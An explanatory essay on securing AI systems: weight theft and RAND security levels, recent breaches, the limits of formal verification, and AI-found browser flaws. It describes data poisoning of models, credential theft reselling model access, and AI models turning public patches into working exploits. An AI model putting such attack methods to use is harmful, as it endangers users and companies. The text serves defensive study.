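# Securing AI systems against cyberattack: the limits of protection, isolation and monitoring

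## What is being protected, and from whom?

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against people who would steal them, alter them or use them to cause harm. An AI system is software and data running on computers, so most of the methods and difficulties of AI security come from ordinary computer security. The main difference is that so much value is concentrated in a few files. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and enormous collections of text, but the resulting model would fit on a few hard drives.

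### The parts of an AI system

Those drives would hold the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. When a user types a question, the system runs the text through billions of multiplications and additions with these numbers and produces an answer a fragment at a time. Whoever has the weights can run the model, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense, but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

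The other parts are harder to secure. Many engineers need to know the architecture for their work, and it is small enough that any of them could memorise it and take it elsewhere. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The other parts also include the source code and the hardware, which ranges from chips and data centres to staff laptops and machines rented from outside cloud providers. Users normally reach the system only through a website or a programming interface (an API), which takes in their text and returns answers without handing over the weights.

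Research know-how is the least tangible part. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Someone could reveal some of them in a casual conversation at a party. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen training method is useless until someone with chips, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they build.

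### Theft, tampering and misuse

Such a system faces three kinds of harm. Theft means copying something secret, such as weights, code or customer records. Tampering means changing the system so that it no longer does what its owner believes it does. An attacker might insert altered software into a product, or add examples to the training data that teach the model a behaviour the attacker has chosen (data poisoning). Misuse through legitimate access happens without a break-in, as when a customer with a valid account asks the model for help with a crime and gets it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that AI companies' own analyses show malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

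A defence against one of these harms may do nothing about another. Encrypted storage does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and a filter on the service's answers does not stop a thief who runs a stolen copy on their own machines. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intrusion had reached datasets and credentials, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

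In another case that year, theft led to tampering. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, discovered in October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. One of its customers was Cursor, which makes a coding tool. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

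Some attacks involve both theft and misuse. Google's investigators call it "LLMjacking" when criminals steal a company's access to a language model and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The criminals don't need access to the model's weights, because they use the ordinary service on someone else's account.

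### Attackers and security levels

Specialists worry most about attacks by states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most for AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. But most attackers are not states, and a company needs a way to say which attackers it can withstand. RAND's 2024 framework provides one, but it covers only theft of the model's weights, not data poisoning or misuse of the service. A high security level under this framework is therefore no evidence that a model will refuse a criminal's request.

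RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar digital ones: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The others cover weaknesses specific to AI software, interception of data and networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and staff, whom an attacker can bribe or extort. The vectors range from exploiting software that nobody has updated to seizing the premises by military force. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, though for a few of the more advanced ones the only evidence is statements from several experts, not a public case.

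Many of these vectors are independent routes to the same file, so a company cannot make up for a careless supplier by buying better encryption.

RAND then sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defined a security level (SL) meant to withstand each one. The sizes below are rough upper bounds.

| Class | Size of the operation | Who falls into it | What the matching level claims |
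|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority targets | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart them |
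| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The handful of operations the most capable states care about most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

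The classes sort operations, and only loosely the people behind them. A skilled criminal group that opportunistically attacks many companies counts as OC2, while the same group working on one company for months counts as OC3. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for very few. Which attackers a developer must defend against therefore depends partly on how badly they want its particular model. OC3 also includes employees, because defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against outside criminals. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

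To match defences to attackers, experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for a single operation by each class of attacker. For most vectors, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters, and adjusted the result with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company preparing only for criminals could overlook them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

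All this rests on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore most reliable for the weakest attackers. It also assumes that a state attacker is foreign and acts in secret. A company has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use force or legal power against it at home.

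RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the four lower levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" the matching operations, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. This is a weaker standard because it concerns what someone could reasonably argue rather than what would probably happen. An organisation could meet every SL5 requirement and still lose its weights to an operation outside "most". RAND added that nobody could yet achieve SL5 in 2024.

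### Perfect protection and the practical aim

No level on RAND's scale comes close to perfect protection, which would mean that no attacker ever succeeds, whatever their resources. Every level is defined against an attacker with a limited budget, and every definition includes the qualifier "likely", "plausibly" or "most".

RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, but attackers can try again, and RAND pointed out that repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one works. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one attempt will probably succeed.

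Defenders therefore settle for making a theft cost more than the attacker is willing to spend, and for ensuring that a successful intruder can take little.

A security measure deters states only if it adds to what they still have to spend on an attack. States build attack tools in advance and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than starting from nothing. For this reason, RAND warned against assuming that if a way of remotely taking over a Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, the browser is safe from any state unwilling to pay that much.

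How far a company can limit the damage from a break-in depends mostly on what it decides beforehand. It can keep fewer copies of its weights and let fewer people reach them. It can send suppliers only the data they need, and rehearse cutting a supplier off, as David recommends after the Fireworks case. Notion, a workplace software company that also used Fireworks, disconnected its systems and deleted its data there when it learned of the breach in early November, but the intruders may already have read some of that data.

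### The public record of stolen weights

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed a leak of one of its models. RAND counted one, arguably both, of these leaks as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Anyone can now download far stronger models.

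Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They presumably did not count leaks like LLaMA's, where the copy probably came from someone with permission to hold it rather than from an intruder.

The Fireworks breach has since made the record less clear. On 9 November 2026 the company disclosed a second intrusion, on 23 and 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers among the data the intruders accessed. This falls well short of the theft of a frontier model, since the weights were incomplete and access does not prove that anyone copied them in usable form. Still, ordinary criminals seeking money reached model weights through a supplier's supplier.

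The short public record of model thefts is weak evidence that few have occurred. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because copies circulated publicly, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. The victim may also fail to notice a theft. Uber, another Fireworks customer, reported that an attacker used valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without triggering its alerts. Even when a company does notice an intrusion, disclosure can be slow. Notion heard on 6 November, two weeks after the second intrusion at Fireworks, that intruders may have reached its customers' data. RAND noted that most intrusions by the strongest attackers last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

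The more likely a theft is to become public, the more the silence counts as evidence against one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance someone has stolen a given company's weights. If nine in ten such thefts became public, hearing nothing would lower that probability to about 9%. If only one in ten did, it would fall only to about 47%. Judging by the experts' testimony, state operations are close to the second case. The silence is therefore decent evidence that no one has posted a leading company's secret weights publicly online, but almost no evidence about what intelligence services already have.

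## Why can no one guarantee that a system has no exploitable flaw?

An exploitable flaw is a mistake that lets an attacker read, change or disrupt something they should not. As with stolen weights, a lack of reports about such flaws is weak evidence that none exist. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, Manfred Paul broke into all the major browsers (Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge). Chrome alone has 3.5 billion users. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) points out that, despite decades of defensive research and a specialist team at Google that hunts for such flaws, most people had evidently been exposed until the browsers' makers repaired the ones Paul used.

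Researchers give several reasons why nobody can guarantee that a system has no exploitable flaw, some much stronger than others. The best counterargument is mathematical proof, which became far more practical in 2026.

### The limits of observation

No observation can show that a system is secure, though a single successful attack shows that it is not. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, attributes this asymmetry to security being about the future. A system that nobody has ever broken into may have no flaws, or it may have one that nobody has found yet, and another year without a break-in would not settle which.

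No observation can refute a claim that a defence is necessary, though one successful attack can refute a claim that it is sufficient. For example, one correct guess would refute the claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is sufficient to prevent guessing. Refuting the claim that a password needs more than six characters would require showing that a password of six characters or fewer is secure, and no one can observe that nobody will ever guess it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule can always reply that someone may guess it tomorrow.

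As a result, security advice tends to accumulate, since new attacks give reasons to add measures but no observation gives a reason to drop one. The total can become absurd. For example, using a different password for each account is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others. But someone who did this for 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

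RAND's security levels include claims that a set of measures is sufficient against certain attackers and claims that each measure is necessary. If crime syndicates repeatedly robbed companies at SL3, that would show that SL3 is not sufficient against them. But nobody could show that a required measure is unnecessary, because a company that left it out and came to no harm may have been lucky.

Comparing companies that use a security measure with those that don't is a weak test of whether the measure works. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to how passengers fare unless the ship sinks. Rare attacks also make the comparison difficult. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, it would take millions of users and several years to see whether a countermeasure works. As a partial remedy, he proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should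 make a visible difference. For example, a company could switch off its outer defences in a test and see whether the inner ones stop a hired attacker.

Herley's argument is about what people can learn from observation. He accepts that a mathematical proof can show that a measure is sufficient if the proof's assumptions hold.

### The limits of computation

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, rules out a program that perfectly detects the flaws in every other program. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. An example is never sending the secret key over the network.

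The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect leak checker and wanted to know whether some program P ever stops. They could write a new program that runs P with no access to the network and then, if P finishes, leaks the key. The new program leaks the key if and only if P stops, so checking it for leaks would also determine whether P stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every P, a perfect leak checker cannot exist.

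Fred Cohen proved a similar result in the 1980s, that no computer virus detector can be perfect. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code. The program would spread if the detector labeled it harmless and do nothing if the detector labeled it a virus, so the detector would be wrong either way.

These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. They still allow proofs about particular programs, so they do not show that secure software is impossible. For instance, it is easy to prove that a program that only adds two numbers never leaks a key.

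They also do not rule out a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker never approves a leaky program, but it rejects some harmless ones. Böhme warns that if it raises too many false alarms, developers may miss the real flaw among them.

Both theorems also assume computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, which is too many to check in practice.

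The theorems matter most to people who have to judge whatever programs strangers send, such as the makers of virus scanners. They restrict developers less, because a developer can write software in a form that is easy to prove things about and refuse to run anything without a proof.

### The arithmetic of layered defence

Attackers also have the advantage of choosing where to attack, and they may need only one way in. If a company had a 99% chance of closing each of RAND's 38 attack vectors, independently of the others, it would have only a 68% chance of closing them all.

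The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that one failure does not expose the system. SL5 calls for eight layers. Suppose each layer is rather weak, with a 0.3 probability that an attacker beats it, and that the layers fail independently. The chance that all eight fail is then 0.3^8, or roughly one in 15,000.

This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single cause that defeats all eight layers at once. The total is then

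0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.0201.

The risk is now about 2%, 300 times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A ninth layer would barely reduce the risk, but halving the chance of the shared cause would halve it. If the 2% applies to each year, the chance of at least one complete failure in ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but shared causes are common because layers usually run on the same foundations. Zenbleed, a flaw in one generation of AMD processors, let anyone who could run code on a machine read data from other programs on it. This worked even from inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Eight layers of software on such a processor would all be exposed to the flaw.

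The layers may also share a compiler, the tool that turns source code, the text programmers write, into instructions for the processor. Ken Thompson explained in his Turing Award lecture how a compiler could add hidden flaws to the programs it builds, with no trace in their source code. Böhme treats this as an infinite regress, because an attacker could also compromise whatever a company relies on to secure its system.

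### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification ends this regress for at least part of a system. An engineer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program may and may not do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that every possible run of the program stays within the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. The proof covers every possible input, unlike ordinary testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries. It does not matter who wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid one. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

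The classic example is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control over the machine. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, covering some 8,700 lines of code, that the kernel does only what its specification allows, even when the programs running on it are malicious. This rules out whole classes of common flaws. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Early use had uncovered 16 defects before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144.

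In 2013 the team also proved that the kernel prevents programs from passing each other information against its security policy. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the way modern processors save time. These processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still affects how long later operations take. An attacker can infer secrets by measuring those times.

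seL4's confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, according to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind the proof. Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of the proven confidentiality, but Spectre leaks data through timing, so the theorem never covered it. The proof was correct about a model of the hardware that left out timing, and it did not guarantee that secrets could not leak from a real computer.

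seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists such gaps. Among other things, the proofs assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the model captures every channel through which information can leak, which the developers say they know is false. The developers still consider the list an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. But they add that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

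### Proofs written by AI

Verifying a small kernel took 20 person-years, and few projects could spare that much labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project motivated by how easily AI now finds and exploits bugs. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made software that other programs build on.

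The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of these inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

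The guarantees are still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 specified entry points, in a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors. A library can also meet such a specification while silently returning a wrong answer, and the specification doesn't cover code that none of the tests reach.

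Other teams soon reported proofs for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google, reported proofs of key security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, down to the machine instructions for ARM processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

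The hard part is now getting those trusted lines right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that a fully AI-driven run can be very good at finding bugs without answering whether the code is correct. In AlphaProof Code, a human guides the agent that writes the specifications, and the system accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification. Otherwise, an AI that wrote both the specification and the proof could settle for a specification that was easy to meet. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things when they say they have "formally verified" something.

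In April 2026 the programmer kirancodes tested how well such a proof holds up under attack. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, which used lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in the Lean language. kirancodes removed every sign of the proofs so that Claude would not give up early, then had it attack the program. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash a part of lean-zip that nobody had verified.

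This is good evidence for verification, since compression software has had memory flaws for decades. But one of lean-zip's main theorems shows that a specification can require very little. It states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, which would be true even of a program that left the data unchanged both times. The theorem also covers only files that the program itself compressed, but an attacker would send one made by hand.

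A specification may also lack a requirement that nobody thought of. Böhme gives the example of Google's Markup tool, which from 2018 let Android users crop images but kept the cropped-out part in the file. Researchers did not discover until 2023 that someone who had cropped a credit card number out of a picture might have shared it anyway. The seL4 developers warn that users may expect things of the kernel that the proven properties do not cover.

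### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend formal verification from software to everything a dangerous AI could use. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, and the checker for one proof system, Metamath, takes only 300 lines of code. They therefore propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety rules. Such a chip would not run a stolen or freely downloaded model that lacked a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without one.

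Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a mathematical proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They conclude that, since computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

The 2026 results support much of this, including the prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce. The argument from Gödel's theorem is less convincing. A proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so the defender lacks a guarantee even though no attack is possible. More importantly, the theorem applies to a formal model of a computer, and a property that holds in the model may fail on the real machine, as happened with Spectre.

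Herley and van Oorschot point out in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that deduction only brings out what is already in its assumptions. Whether a model fits reality has to be checked by observation. Newton's formula for falling bodies assumes that there is no air, which is reasonable for a brick but wrong for a feather. Herley's original asymmetry therefore applies to models of computers too. An attack can show that a model is incomplete, but no observation can show that it is complete.

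Attackers can target the assumptions behind a security proof. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two small secure computing designs with published security proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe AI, nobody could prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that such a proof would work only for a fictitious AI that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. Goertzel also points out that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. The paper also includes the broader suspicion that nobody can prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems. That suspicion looks too pessimistic for ordinary software, given the proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries, but those proofs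 provide little evidence about AI models.

Tegmark and Omohundro themselves consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be formally verified. The leading models are still neural networks, so for now formal verification can protect the software around a model, including the software that protects its weights, but it cannot show that the model will refuse to help a criminal.

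On hardware, they call for formal models of chips and of every physically possible attack on them, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys, which they list as still unsolved. Böhme more modestly proposes that whenever someone breaks a verified system, its developers should repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw. After Spectre, that would mean adding timing to the model of the processor. Even this is a large task, because the seL4 team would have to describe every way a processor's speed can depend on a secret, including in processors that do not exist yet.

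No specification of the software covers the judgement of the people who use it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A system with this property would still have let in the intruders at Fireworks, because they used the company's own credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite the claim that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles could not launch without the code would have been correct, but it would have given little protection because the code was so easy to guess.

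Tegmark and Omohundro know that attackers can persuade, bribe or blackmail people. They propose taking dangerous decisions away from small groups and building the rules into tamper-resistant hardware. Further formal rules, such as requiring a vote, would govern any changes. Someone would still have to write all these rules, and an attacker could bribe or deceive the voters.

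## Will AI that finds software flaws cheaply leave attackers with none?

Few programs come with a proof, so most developers still have to look for flaws and repair the ones they find. Attackers look for the same flaws, and the most valuable to them are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired. In April 2026 Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that developers would soon be able to find them all.

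The evidence so far suggests that defenders will have the advantage in the long run for software with a full-time team and fast updates, but that attackers currently have it for most other software.

### Mozilla's results

In February, Mozilla began using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, 22 of which described security-sensitive bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Fourteen of these bugs were high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity bugs as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, to find another 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150.

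Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Its recent fixes included a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, including those found by other methods, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

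Older models had raised too many false alarms to be useful. This changed because the models improved and Mozilla let the AI write and run a test for each suspected bug, so that it could discard any it failed to reproduce.

Some people doubted the numbers. The official advisory for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* put the true count closer to three. Mozilla replied that it groups bugs found by its own staff, and that three of the entries together covered 316 bugs, including some it had found by other means.

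That confirms the number of bugs but not how dangerous they were. Mozilla usually looks at how the program crashes and assumes the worst, rather than checking whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Even a high-severity bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker is usually still confined to a sandbox and needs more bugs to get out. The 271 vulnerabilities therefore amounted to far fewer than 271 complete ways to break in.

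### Why cheap discovery could help defenders

Browser makers, like other defenders, had long settled for making attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Automated tools missed some flaws that experts found by reading the code. Holley argues that this gap favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw. If AI can find whatever an expert can, every flaw becomes cheap to find and the attackers' advantage shrinks.

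Cheaper flaw-finding helps defenders, even though attackers can use AI too, because it can make finding every flaw affordable. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and each takes $100,000 of expert work to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and pays $100,000, while the defender would have to pay $30 million to find them all. If AI cuts the price to $1,000 per flaw, the defender still pays 300 times as much as the attacker, but the total is only $300,000. A company can afford that, and once it has repaired all the flaws, the attacker has none left to find.

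AI can leave attackers with no flaws to exploit only if defenders search first, with tools as good as the attackers', and miss almost nothing. Holley reports that Mozilla has found no category of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. flyingpenguin objects that 23 of the 25 advisory entries credited to Anthropic are memory-handling mistakes, a single, familiar category. Mozilla later published a more varied sample of reports, but it chose the sample itself.

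Holley also expects no flaws in Firefox that humans couldn't understand, because people designed it in modules they could reason about. He adds in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for humans to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

New code also brings new flaws. If developers add *a* flaws a month, and find and fix a fraction *f* of the existing ones each month, the number of flaws settles at *a*/*f*. With 20 new flaws a month, it settles at 200 if developers fix 10% of existing flaws each month, and at 25 if they fix 80%. Better searching makes flaws scarcer, but the number reaches zero only if developers stop adding them. Mozilla's plan to scan each change as it enters the code is therefore at least as important as clearing the backlog.

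### Sparse or dense flaws

Every program has a finite number of flaws because it has a finite length. Whether those flaws are sparse or dense is an older and harder question. Repairing a flaw removes a significant share of the total if flaws are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense, because an attacker can easily find another.

Suppose an attacker secretly knows of one randomly chosen flaw in Firefox. If Firefox had 400 flaws before Mozilla repaired 271, there is a 68% chance that the attacker's flaw was among them. If it had 100,000, the chance is about 0.3%.

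Data on how often separate searches find the same flaws would help to tell the two cases apart. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. If the catches are *n* and *m* fish and *k* appear in both, the pond holds roughly *nm*/*k* fish.

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, provides suitable figures for V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' JavaScript code. Over six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli, a fuzz-testing tool, found 37, with an overlap of 25%. If the 25% is a share of all the distinct flaws found, both tools found about 16 of them. The estimated total is then 45 × 37 / 16, or about 104, including 38 that neither tool found. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, and in separate experiments he found an overlap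 of roughly 60%. With that overlap, the same counts would give a total of about 54, including only three that neither tool found.

Both estimates suggest that flaws are sparse, but they cover only flaws that at least one of the tools can find. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, also provides some evidence of rediscovery. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 18 cases in which someone had already patched a flaw by the time Anthropic reported it.

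If flaws are sparse, the same amount of searching should find fewer of them over time. Firefox shows no clear sign of this yet. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 167 vulnerabilities fixed in the 27 October release, 108 of them high-severity. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) counts 110 in the 24 November release. Firefox now has a major release every two weeks, so this works out to roughly 220 to 330 fixes a month. That is fewer than in April but still about ten times the 2025 rate.

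Such comparisons are rough. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the new totals are more comparable to April's 423 bugs than to the 41 entries for Firefox 150. The totals also leave out how hard Mozilla searched and how old the bugs were. Mozilla may have nearly cleared its old bugs if most of those found in November were in recent code, but it still has many left to find if most were decades old.

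Sceptics expect the gain to be temporary, as it was with fuzz testing. Fuzzing found many bugs in browsers but missed others that AI found years later, and the next generation of models may likewise find bugs that current models miss. A reader commenting on a blog post about Mozilla's results objected that people find more bugs every time they look harder. Groß's results partly support this, since each tool found flaws that the other missed.

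Changes that block a whole type of attack are more likely to last. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged part. Mozilla froze those objects so that nobody could alter them, rather than repairing each case. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI later tried this route many times and failed. A change like this helps even if the software has a great many flaws.

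### The race to update

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a patch as soon as its developers publish it, which may be days before users receive it.

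In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured this risk for the research group Epoch AI. They gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the research on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total.

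The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. So Firefox still had at least one flaw useful to attackers after months of intensive scanning.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. They recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster. Mozilla released security updates roughly weekly in October and November, according to its list of advisories, but even a week is much longer than the AI needed.

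Attacks can also begin before a flaw is public. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, cite Amazon's finding that attackers began trying to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a language used by much of the web, four days before the flaws were disclosed in October. The flaws had leaked. Ezra and Zhang add that the time taken to patch flaws has barely changed, but their article promotes investment opportunities in security, so the claim needs better evidence.

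Browser defenders still have better long-term prospects than attackers. They can scan new code before release and send repairs to most users automatically. They also largely control the delay that the Epoch AI attacks exploited. For now, each flaw that AI finds for them can briefly give attackers an opportunity.

### Software that nobody repairs quickly

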